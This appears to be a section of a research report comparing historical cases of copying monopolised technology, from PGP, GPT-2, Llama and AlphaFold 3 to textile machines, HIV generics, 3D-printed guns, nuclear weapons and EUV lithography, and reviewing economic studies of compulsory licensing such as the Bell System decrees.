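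Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, used much longer keys than the rules allowed. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote it by combining well-known techniques. It appeared on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, in June 1991. Federal prosecutors began to investigate Zimmermann in 1993, and he told them that other people had put the program online, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*. They closed the case without charges in January 1996. The letter that his lawyer, Dubois, published in a *News Release* gave no reason.

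Diffie and Landau suspect that a book had something to do with it. MIT Press had printed PGP's entire source code in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, so anyone abroad could buy the book and scan it. The government did not try to stop publication. Officials maintained that they could control code in electronic form, but never claimed that power over printed code.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the distinction in February 1995, when he sued for the right to publish an encryption program online without a licence, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In December 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel found parts of the export rules unconstitutional, and a panel of appeal judges agreed with her in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government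 issued new export rules first and the rehearing never took place, so Bernstein's two wins set no binding precedent.

The government relaxed its export controls slowly over the same years. In 1993 it proposed an 80-bit encryption standard with built-in access for officials, and almost nobody adopted it. In 1998 it loosened the rules for 56-bit products, but by then customers wanted 128 bits. In September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that the rules would largely stop depending on key length, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Anyone could now post open-source encryption online after notifying the Commerce Department, and companies could export ordinary retail products after a single review. The government kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and sales of equipment for large communications networks.

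PGP met three of the four conditions from the start: it was strong, available early, and able to run on computers people already owned. It lacked the fourth, clear permission, so most people never used it or anything like it. Diffie and Landau wrote in 2000 that the share of the world's communications protected by cryptography was still "minuscule". Although PGP had by then been circulating free for more than eight years, the companies that could have built strong encryption into ordinary products still had to obey the export rules.

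It is hard to say how much PGP contributed to the change. Diffie and Landau rank the growth of the internet first among the causes, because online trade needed encryption. Foreign competitors were also gaining, the armed forces wanted secure off-the-shelf products, and a bill to loosen the rules had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. Open-source software also made the rules harder to enforce. Export controls depend on an identifiable manufacturer, but a free operating system could be exported without encryption, which programmers abroad could then add. Business lobbying probably had more influence than the copies of PGP, though the copies made the old policy look pointless.

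The administration changed the rules itself and so avoided a new law that would have reduced its powers. It could still tighten the rules later, and the Commerce Department used export licensing against Anthropic in 2026. Zimmermann sold his company in the late 1990s, and eWeek reported his complaint that the buyer, Network Associates, had all but shelved PGP. The GNU project's free version, GnuPG, remained available.

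### GPT-2 and Llama

When OpenAI started in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code. It released the weights of its first language model, GPT-1, but in February 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published a paper describing the model and released progressively larger versions. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, 1.5 billion parameters. They had followed OpenAI's description of its training data and used about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November.

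The replication took six months, but it did not push OpenAI back towards openness. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and much of the industry kept weights and training methods private from GPT-3 in 2020 onwards. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, which made it too large for two graduates with free cloud credits to replicate. BLOOM, an open-weight model of similar size, did not appear until July 2022. Its developers trained it on a French public supercomputer, so a government helped to pay for a copy instead of seizing the original.

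Meta took a middle course with Llama, announcing the model on 24 February 2023 and offering the weights to researchers who applied. Somebody leaked the weights to the public on 3 March. Meta reported that a fairly small version, with 13 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on most tests, and within about a week of the leak a programmer had Llama running on a laptop. The leaked model therefore met the capacity condition in a way that today's largest open models, such as Kimi K3, do not.

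The leak did not meet the permission condition. Meta first tried to have the leaked files taken down, and a company that built a product on them risked a lawsuit. On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download. The licence allowed most commercial use but required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta first. Björkegren reports that by 2024 Meta counted nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models.

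The leak may have hastened that decision, but Meta had other reasons for it. Meta made its money from advertising, so giving a model away lost it little revenue, and it had already been willing to share Llama with researchers. OpenAI did sell access to its models, but the leak hardly threatened those sales. Llama was a good substitute for a model almost three years old, but it was well behind GPT-4, which OpenAI launched eleven days after the leak.

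### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind published the science behind AlphaFold 3 but restricted access to the model, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, had been open. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024, DeepMind released neither the code nor the weights and offered only a website for limited, non-commercial use. Many scientists protested that they could not check the work. In November DeepMind released the code and let academics apply for the weights, again for non-commercial use only.

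Competitors had already begun to copy AlphaFold 3. The *Nature* paper described the method in detail, and the main source of training data, the Protein Data Bank, is a public archive of experimentally determined structures. In September 2024 the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1. The company reported that the model correctly placed the small molecule in 77% of cases on a standard test, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 on 20 November, about six months after the *Nature* paper, under a licence that allowed commercial use. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released another reproduction, Protenix.

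In 2026 the copies were close to AlphaFold 3 but did not match it in everything. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) rates AlphaFold 3 as still better at predicting protein structure, but finds that the Boltz models have useful features it lacks, such as an estimate of how strongly a molecule will bind to its target. A drug company may care more about a binding estimate than about a small difference in accuracy, and it is not allowed to use AlphaFold 3 anyway.

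DeepMind's licence makes the comparison harder to settle. *BioEmu2* (2026), which tested several structure-prediction models on the same tasks, left out AlphaFold 3 "for licensing reasons". *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 on different kinds of chip, but the licence allowed its predictions to be published only for non-commercial use and did not allow the weights to be passed on.

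The restriction also means that the open copies benefit more from outside improvements. *Blitz* (2026) describes a way to speed up both AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. Its developers plan to release the faster Boltz-2 openly, while anyone who wants the faster AlphaFold 3 must first get authorised weights and will not receive the developers' own retrained version. If other teams do the same, the open models will gain from work that DeepMind's model helped to inspire.

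All of these models can run on a single powerful graphics chip, so users do not depend on a few large hosting companies. Because of the copies, DeepMind can no longer decide who may use this kind of model commercially. But the copies give no access to whatever Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company in drug discovery, has since developed and kept private.

### What the copiers had to work with

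The copiers started from very different positions, but somebody had always published a large part of what they needed.

| Copy | What the copier could already obtain | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| PC clones | IBM's technical details and standard parts | Clone makers, from sales |
| GNU and Linux | Working Unix systems and their manuals | Volunteers, later IBM and other firms |
| PGP | Academic work on encryption | Zimmermann, with his own time |
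| GPT-2 replication | OpenAI's paper and public web pages | Google, with free computing |
| Leaked Llama | The weights themselves | Meta |
| AlphaFold 3 copies | The *Nature* paper and a public data archive | Start-ups, a university and ByteDance |

The last column matters more as costs rise. One person could write PGP, and $50,000 was enough to replicate GPT-2, but a lone programmer could not build a leading AI model today, and a grant of that size would not pay for one. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI now do the work that students and volunteers once did.

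These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the copies that worked. The GNU project spent years on a kernel, the Hurd, which never became a practical rival to Linux. ReactOS, a free system meant to run Windows programs, began in the 1990s, and its developers still described it as unfinished test software in 2025. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a model of GPT-2's size and then decided not to release it. These three efforts left a public record, but a company that tried to match a rival's product and quietly gave up usually would not.

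The delays, which range from a week for Llama to eight years for GNU and Linux, are biased in the same way. They all come from copies that succeeded, so they will tend to understate how long the next copy takes. In each case the copier could also study the original or a detailed description of it. A copier would have much less to work from if a monopolist published nothing and used its best model only inside the company.

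## Case histories: machines, medicines and weapons

Copying a physical product such as a machine, a pill or a bomb takes materials, equipment and skilled people, which can be harder to get than the design.

### Textile machinery

By the late 18th century Britain had the best cotton-spinning machines in the world, and Parliament tried to keep them there. Parliament had already made it a crime in 1719 to recruit British craftsmen for work abroad. It banned the export of textile tools in 1774 and of textile machines, models and plans in 1781. By 1786 similar bans covered equipment for making metal goods, paper, glass, pottery and leather.

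Foreign buyers wanted the workers at least as much as the machines. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* explains that a foreign business with the machine or its design often made little progress without experienced people. John Holker, an exile from near Manchester, spent several decades obtaining tools and samples for the French government and luring English workmen to France, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*.

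Samuel Slater was the most famous of the emigrants. He had apprenticed in Derbyshire under a partner of Richard Arkwright, who patented a water-powered spinning frame in 1769. In 1789 Slater sailed for America, reportedly dressed as a farm worker and carrying no drawings. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already owned spinning machines that local mechanics had made, but nobody could get them to work well. Slater built working ones from memory, and by the end of 1790 he had a mill running in Pawtucket.

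That was 21 years after Arkwright's patent but little more than a year after Slater arrived. The bans did not cause the whole delay, since the Revolutionary War took up eight of those years. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, historian David Jeremy's study of the Philadelphia region from 1770 to 1820, attributes the timing of the transfer to market forces and technical constraints as well as to efforts to block or encourage it.

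Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, used Board of Trade records to trace the bans and found that they became more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite officials' ingenuity. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog summary of his article, mentions that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Emigrants could lie about their trade. Samuel Mearbeck had left England with his cutlery tools. In a letter of January 1817, he recalled telling customs officers in Boston that the blame for a false oath lay with whoever demanded it, and that they laughed and wrote it down.

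Over time, the most valuable knowledge also moved from individual craftsmen to small teams and then into machine tools. Parliament let artisans emigrate from 1824 but kept its ban on exporting many machines, so a mechanic could legally go abroad to build a machine he was barred from exporting. The Board of Trade licensed some exports from 1825, and Parliament ended the remaining restrictions in 1843. Many British manufacturers had opposed the policy, partly because it lost them customers and partly because it gave other countries a reason to develop their own machines.

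Slater's mill was comparable to a British one and legal under American law. But American capacity grew slowly, because each new mill needed people who could build and maintain the machines. Britain remained the leading cotton manufacturer for decades after losing its monopoly on the technology.

### HIV medicines

From 1996, combinations of three antiretroviral drugs made HIV a treatable infection for people who could afford them. In 2000 a year's treatment cost $15,000 or more at the patent holders' prices, and most people with HIV lived in Africa, where hardly anyone could pay that.

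In February 2001 Cipla, an Indian company that makes generic medicines (versions of drugs that other firms developed), offered a three-drug AIDS combination to Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, for $350 per patient per year, and to governments for $600. The same combination cost about $10,400 in the United States. Within two weeks Cipla had confirmed that any developing country's government could buy at $600 without limits on time, place or quantity, according to MSF's *Progress Reported on Implementation of Offer for More Affordable Anti-AIDS Drug* (2001).

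| Date | Price per patient per year | Supplier or type of offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Under $3,000 | Brazil's three-drug combination |
| 2000 | $15,000 or more | Patent holders |
| 2001 | About $1,000 | Patent holders' discounts for poor countries |
| February 2001 | $350 to $600 | Cipla |
| April 2003 | $727 | Patent holders' lowest price |
| April 2003 | $201 | Cheapest generic |
| 2004 | $244 | Cheapest combined pill approved by the World Health Organization (WHO) |
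| 2005 | $140 | Generics |
| July 2011 | $61 | Generics |

The 2003 figures come from MSF's *Untangling the Web of Price Reductions* (2003), those for Brazil and 2004 from MSF (2004), and the last from MSF's *Untangling the Web* (2011). MSF campaigned for generics, but it recorded prices the companies themselves had quoted. The 2004 price covers only pills that had passed WHO's quality checks, which probably explains why it is higher than the 2003 price.

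The rest come from Open Philanthropy's *A Dollar A Day*, which divides the fall in price into three stages. Activists first persuaded patent holders to offer charitable prices of about $1,000. Deliberately creating a generic market then brought the price down to about $350, and further interventions in that market brought it to $140. So the largest drop in dollars came before generics were widely available. The threat of copying may still have contributed to that drop, because Brazil had already shown that a much cheaper combination was possible.

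Patent holders cut their prices again once generics arrived, but in 2003 they were still charging more than three times as much as the cheapest generic firm. They probably had little reason to match its price, since they made most of their money in rich countries. Cipla also combined three drugs in one pill, which patients found easier to take. Three different companies owned those drugs, and none of them could make the combined pill without the others' agreement.

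Indian patent law made this possible. From 1972 India granted patents on ways of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself, so a firm could sell any drug if it found another way to make it. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), which took effect in 1995, required patents on medicines themselves but gave India until 2005 to introduce them. By 2001 Indian firms had large factories and decades of practice in copying drugs. Open Philanthropy considers such companies essential to the generic market.

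A patent in the buyer's country could still block imports. TRIPS allowed governments to override patents with a compulsory licence, but the United States and the drug companies pressured countries that tried to use such powers. In April 2001, after a public outcry, 39 companies dropped a lawsuit against South Africa over a law that made it easier to import cheaper medicines. That November, trade ministers meeting in Doha declared that each country could decide its own grounds for a compulsory licence.

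A country without drug factories could license a patent but still had nobody to make the medicine, and TRIPS required other countries to use their licensed production mainly for their home markets. Governments agreed to waive that rule in 2003, but the procedure was cumbersome, and for years its only use was a shipment of HIV medicine from Canada to Rwanda. Larger countries found it useful to threaten to issue a licence. Brazil obtained several discounts this way before issuing a licence in 2007 for the drug efavirenz, after rejecting a 30% price cut from the patent holder, Merck. It then imported generic efavirenz from India.

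From 2001 all four conditions for an effective copy held across much of the developing world, but not in the United States or Europe, where patents kept the generics out and prices stayed high. The low prices also applied first to older drugs. MSF's *Untangling the Web of Price Reductions* (2007) put the 2007 price of a newer and better combination at $339. The cheapest combination in the table contained stavudine, which WHO was by then advising countries to phase out because of its side effects. Since India began granting patents on medicines, generic firms have often needed the patent holder's permission to copy new drugs, and that permission may exclude some countries.

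### 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a non-profit company in Texas, published files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable handgun. Its founder, Cody Wilson, wanted to make the state's power to regulate guns technologically irrelevant, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). Within days the State Department ordered him to remove the files. The department considered the files technical data under arms-export law, the same view it had taken of encryption code in the early 1990s.

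Defense Distributed complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites. Other designers later published their own guns.

The company sued, and in September 2016 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the government (The Washington Times, 2016). The State Department then changed its position and settled in 2018. Several states persuaded a judge to block the settlement. The federal government later moved most ordinary firearms to the Commerce Department's export rules, which require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files openly online.

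New Jersey also sent Defense Distributed a cease-and-desist letter, quoted in the Supreme Court filing *Appendix Volume 2 of 2* (2026), and passed a law restricting distribution of the files. A federal appeals court upheld the state's restrictions in February 2026. The judges accepted that computer code could be protected speech but found that the company had not presented enough facts to show that its own code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). Knapp's *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (2026) reported that the court refused to rehear the case in April. Defense Distributed's *Application for Extension* (2026) asked the Supreme Court for more time to appeal.

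After 13 years the government can still restrict a known publisher, but it has not been able to remove the files from circulation. Guns made from the files have had little effect on commercial manufacturers, because most American adults can lawfully buy a better gun from a shop. They matter mainly to people who cannot, or who want a gun without a serial number. In this case copying weakened the state's control and spread a dangerous capability, but it put no pressure on any company's prices.

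### Nuclear weapons

In August 1945, days after dropping two atomic bombs on Japan, the US government published a general account of the science behind them. It tried to keep the rest secret, partly through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but spies helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. No company or private group has built one, although much of the physics has been in textbooks for decades.

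The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large, expensive plants with specialised equipment. Governments can watch the few suppliers of that equipment and can often detect the plants. Inspectors can weigh the material, seal it and compare it with a country's records. They can't do this with ideas, which scientists take with them when they move abroad.

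Libya bought designs and enrichment equipment from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists many things a country needs besides the will to build a bomb, including the materials, processing plants, money, a test site, several kinds of specialist and an institution able to manage a very large construction project.

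MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argue that tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. In an article for The Independent, they write that physicists on the wartime American project expected the nuclear material to be hard to produce and the bomb itself to be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because the job would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

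Britain's experience fits this argument. Some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain still took more than five years to build a bomb, from the decision in 1947 to the first test in 1952. The original American project took about three years. Britain also had far less money and industry to spare, so missing know-how explains only part of the difference.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented". If all design work stopped and the last designers had no successors, a later programme would have to rediscover some of what they knew. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly thinks disarmament would be hardest to reverse if states dismantled the whole system of materials, skills and institutions around the weapons.

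There is evidence that tacit knowledge matters less for design than some have argued. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from published information, and experts judged the result credible. But nobody built the bomb, so the exercise did not test whether they could obtain the materials or do most of the engineering.

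Politics has also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Japan and Germany have the scientists and industry for a weapons programme, but both have chosen to rely on American protection. Physical controls therefore work less well on a determined government than the small number of nuclear states suggests. They have worked much better against private groups, which cannot build a hidden enrichment industry.

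### Chipmaking machines

Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips, including those that run AI models. Each machine costs about $250 million. As Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) explains, lasers hit droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Most materials, including the glass in ordinary lenses, absorb this light, so the machine steers it in a vacuum with extremely precise mirrors from the German company Zeiss.

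ASML had its first working prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2001, but chips made with its EUV machines did not reach the market until 2019. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* quotes Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, who points out that ASML's former rivals Nikon and Canon once dominated lithography but never managed to make an EUV machine. The machine has more than 100,000 components, and a chip factory also needs materials and masks that work with it.

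The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and ASML has never sold one there. The Chinese government responded with a large secret project. Reuters, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the project, reported that a team that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. They worked under false names, and one received an identity card in his false name along with his signing bonus. The team used parts from older ASML machines and export-restricted components from Japan.

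Like Slater, the engineers carried knowledge that their former employer could not take back. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and still works in Beijing. Reuters's sources said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

The prototype produced EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters described it in December 2025, and news reports in October 2026 still mentioned none. It is much larger than ASML's machine, and its builders have struggled to obtain mirrors as good as those from Zeiss. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

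Other Chinese teams are working on parts of the problem. In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source but did not switch it on for visitors. The company claimed an output of 15 watts, about 3% of the roughly 500 watts that commercial production needs, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* adds that Langdao seems to measure the power at the plasma, before losses on the way to the wafer, so the true gap may be wider.

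Analysts at the bank UBS think China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, and they place its lithography roughly where ASML was in 2004, according to TrendForce (2026). This forecast can be consistent with the 2030 target, because a prototype that makes a few working chips would meet the target, while a factory needs a machine that runs reliably day and night. Ahn thinks a single demonstration is possible but mass production within ten years is unlikely.

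ASML needed about 18 years to get from its prototype to commercial chips. The imitations that Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied took, on average, about 70% as long as the originals. At that ratio, a Chinese machine would be in commercial use in about 2037. The estimate is crude, because China knows that the technology works and has ASML parts to study, but it has to replace suppliers that ASML could work with.

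Outsiders who rely on Chinese announcements can overestimate or underestimate the country's progress. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that companies and local governments exaggerate their progress to win recognition and funding from Beijing. But it also called EUV machines "firmly out of reach" shortly before Reuters revealed the prototype, which had been developed in secret.

China has got further with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. A state-owned company in Shanghai began producing an advanced type in 2026 and planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. ASML makes about 130 a year (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). The Chinese machines still need more testing. In November another supplier, SMEE, presented new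 machines of simpler, older types (iXBT, *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин*, 2026).

Chipmakers can use DUV machines to make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times. Three exposures cost about as much as one on an EUV machine, according to an expert in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, and EUV is cheaper once a layer needs four. Each extra exposure also adds defects. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has used this method to approach the density of chips that leading foreign firms made several years earlier. It used machines bought from ASML, so the method did not end its dependence on that company.

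ASML's shares fell 8% on the July news about Chinese DUV machines, but the company remains the only supplier of EUV machines. If the Shenzhen project succeeds, ASML will have a competitor, but hardly an open copy of its technology. The Chinese government runs the project in secret and wants the machines for its own chip industry, so it could restrict sales as the Netherlands and the United States do now.

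### The cases compared

In the table, time to copy starts when the original appeared, unless another starting point is given. The delays are only roughly comparable, because some copiers began at once and others waited years for a reason to start. For encryption and guns, the "incumbent" is a government whose control the copies weakened.

| Case | Time to copy | Main bottleneck | Effect on the incumbent | State response |
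|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM PC | 10 months | A lawful BIOS | Strong sales for several years, then loss of control over the standard | Courts protected BIOS code but allowed independent versions |
| Unix | 8 years from the GNU announcement | A working kernel | Sellers of commercial Unix lost customers | Some governments promoted Linux |
| Strong encryption | Over a decade from the published method to PGP | Permission to export | Export policy became harder to defend | Criminal investigation, then looser rules in 2000 |
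| GPT-2 | 6 months | Computing power | OpenAI released the full model but kept later ones closed | None |
| Llama | About a week, by leak | Permission to use it | Meta released the next version openly | None |
| AlphaFold 3 | 4 to 6 months | Training a new model | DeepMind lost control over commercial use of such models | None |
| Textile machinery | 21 years for Arkwright's frame in America | Skilled workers | Britain lost exclusivity but kept its lead | Bans on emigration to 1824 and on machine exports to 1843 |
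| HIV medicines | About 5 years from the first triple therapy | Patents | Deep price cuts in poor countries, little change in rich ones | Compulsory licences and looser trade rules |
| 3D-printed guns | No delay; the designer released the files | Permission to publish | Governments lost some control; gun makers lost little | Removal order, export licensing and state bans |
| Nuclear weapons | 4 years for the Soviet Union; no open copy | Enriched uranium or plutonium | The United States lost its monopoly to other states | Secrecy, export controls and inspections |
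| EUV machines | No commercial copy 25 years after the first prototype | Mirrors, light source and integration | ASML is still the only supplier | Western export bans; Chinese state funding |

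## Measured effects of forcing technology open or keeping it secret

Economists estimate the effect of an order to open or restrict inventions by comparing later inventions in the fields it covered with those in similar fields it didn't cover. Suppose inventors file 10 patents a year on dyes and 10 on solvents, and the government then opens the existing dye patents to everyone. If filings rise to 15 a year for dyes and 12 for solvents, the estimated effect is 3 patents a year, because dyes would probably have gained the other 2 anyway. The estimate depends on the assumption that filings in both fields would otherwise have grown equally.

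Most of these studies count new patents or citations. A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so citations roughly measure follow-on invention.

### German chemical patents after the First World War

German firms received 70% of the American patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. In October 1917 the Trading with the Enemy Act let American firms use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort. A week before the armistice, Congress voted to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. The government confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents. From 1919 to 1926 the Chemical Foundation licensed them cheaply, and several firms could license the same one. American firms licensed 727 of the patents.

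Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, sorted about 129,000 chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow categories. American firms had taken licences in 336 of them. After 1918, American inventors gained about 0.15 more patents a year in each of these categories than in the others, an increase of nearly 25% on the average of 0.62. Other versions of the calculation give increases of 16% to 40%. French inventors, who could not get the licences, did not patent more in the same categories.

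The main weakness of Moser and Voena's study is that American firms chose what to license, and they tended to choose fields where Americans were behind. Before the Act, American inventors had half of the patents in the licensed categories, compared with 85% across all the categories with enemy patents available to license. Americans probably took longer to catch up as a result, and the estimated effect of each licence grew when Moser and Voena corrected for how firms chose.

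Firms had taken most of the licences by 1922, but the increase became clear only in patents granted from 1927 and reached full strength from 1931. Processing at the patent office accounted for two or three years of the delay. American chemists also needed time to learn the processes. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. The German firm BASF had left details of the catalysts out of its patents on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, and American firms took nearly a decade to replicate it. Winthrop Chemical had acquired Bayer's production machinery as well as its patents, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell, because the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors.

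Du Pont's later inventions suggest that firms learned by making the products. Moser and Voena found that Du Pont's own licences affected its patenting about four times as much as other firms' licences did. Confiscation gave American firms immediate permission to make the products, but in many fields they needed years of practice to make comparable ones.

### Bell's patents in 1956

In 1956, the Bell System, the telephone group headed by AT&T, owned or controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its operating companies bought all their equipment from the group's own manufacturer, Western Electric, which made more than 90% of the country's telecommunications equipment. The Justice Department had sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the group. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell's laboratories, lobbied to keep the group whole. The case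 ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. Bell stayed intact, but it had to license its existing patents free of charge and keep out of every business except telecommunications.

The decree opened 7,820 patents. About 42% were mainly useful for making telephone equipment, and the rest applied to industries in which Bell did not compete, such as machine tools and audio equipment. Researchers can therefore compare the decree's effects in markets that Bell controlled and markets that it did not.

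Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched 4,533 of the Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations before 1949. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents about 17% more than they would have without the decree. The increase began a year before the decree, probably because Bell had proposed compulsory licensing at reasonable royalties in talks with the government in 1954. It faded around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

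Newcomers gained the most from the decree. Individual inventors and young, small companies cited Bell's patents 32% more after it, compared with about 6% more for everyone else. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1% to 6% of sales, with lower rates for companies that had patents to trade. Start-ups seldom had many. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had agreements with Bell, so they gained nothing from the decree. Their citations of Bell's patents did not rise, which makes it less likely that a general surge of interest in Bell's technology caused the increase among other companies and inventors.

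Almost all the extra citations came from outside telecommunications. Rival telephone makers could now use Bell's designs for free, but the operating companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was "rather a useless thing" without a market for the product. The published version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) also reports a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

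This result is discouraging for open copies, because rivals had legal permission and a published design, but the main customer for telephone equipment was Bell's own group of companies. Teece would count that customer among Bell's complementary assets. The result is strong evidence that distribution matters, but weaker evidence about production capacity, because nobody measured whether rivals could have built enough telephones if Bell's companies had been willing to buy them.

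The comparison between industries assumes that free licences would have had similar effects in both if Bell had controlled neither. Watzinger and colleagues found no sign that Bell's own telecommunications patenting was slowing down, as it might have if telecommunications had fewer good ideas left to develop. They also estimate that, in the long run, new patents rose by about 25% in technology categories that contained an opened Bell patent, relative to similar categories without one. This estimate is less convincing because the increase began in 1953, the year before Bell proposed compulsory licensing, so part of it may reflect the growth of electronics.

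Outside telecommunications, the opened patents helped create new industries. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore credited the antitrust suit with allowing the independent semiconductor industry to "really get started". These firms built businesses in markets the decree had barred Bell from entering, so their success did not threaten its control of telephones.

### The breakup of Bell in 1984

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and the new settlement took away Bell's captive customers. On 1 January 1984 the local telephone companies separated from AT&T and became seven independent businesses. They had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks, and they could buy equipment from anyone.

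*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared American patents in the technologies where Bell was active with patents in similar technologies where it was not.

| | 1956 decree | 1984 breakup |
|---|---|---|
| What rivals gained | Free use of Bell's existing patents | A chance to sell to Bell's former local companies |
| Invention in telecommunications | Little or no increase in citations to Bell's patents | 19% more patents than in similar fields |
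| Bell's own invention | Slightly less work building on its own patents | 24% fewer patents, but as many important ones |

The 19% estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 31%. Spending on telecommunications research also jumped after the breakup, so companies were probably inventing more, not just patenting more of their inventions.

Watzinger and Schnitzer also note that Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and that the number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. They found a similar rise in invention, about 15%, in oil technologies after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. Standard Oil had used its control of transport to shut out rival refiners, much as Bell used its local networks.

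The two Bell cases suggest that rivals needed access to customers more than they needed free patents. However, telephone technology changed a great deal in the 28 years between the cases, and regulators had already forced Bell to connect some competitors in the 1970s. Rivals could also draw on decades of published technology after the breakup, so it does not show that access to customers alone would have been enough.

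### Patents struck down in court, and the human genome

Judges sometimes rule that a company's patent was never valid. Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, studied rulings by the American appeals court that hears patent cases. The court assigns judges at random, and some are more willing to strike down patents than others, so chance partly decides which patents survive. According to Watzinger and colleagues, later inventors cited a patent about 50% more after judges struck it down. They also point out that people go to court over unusually important patents. The effect for an ordinary patent is probably smaller. As in the Bell case, the increase came from small companies, which began to build on patents that large companies had lost.

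Sampat and Williams (2015) found that patents on human genes had no effect on later research. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Williams had found that a different kind of restriction on genes did have a substantial effect.

Around 2000, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and a company called Celera were racing to sequence the human genome. The public project put its data online for anyone to use, while Celera used contracts to restrict copying and charged companies for commercial use. Celera's restrictions on a gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, which took at most about two years. Williams compared the genes Celera had restricted with genes the public project sequenced over the same period. By 2009, scientists had produced about 20% to 30% less research and fewer diagnostic tests based on Celera's genes than on the others.

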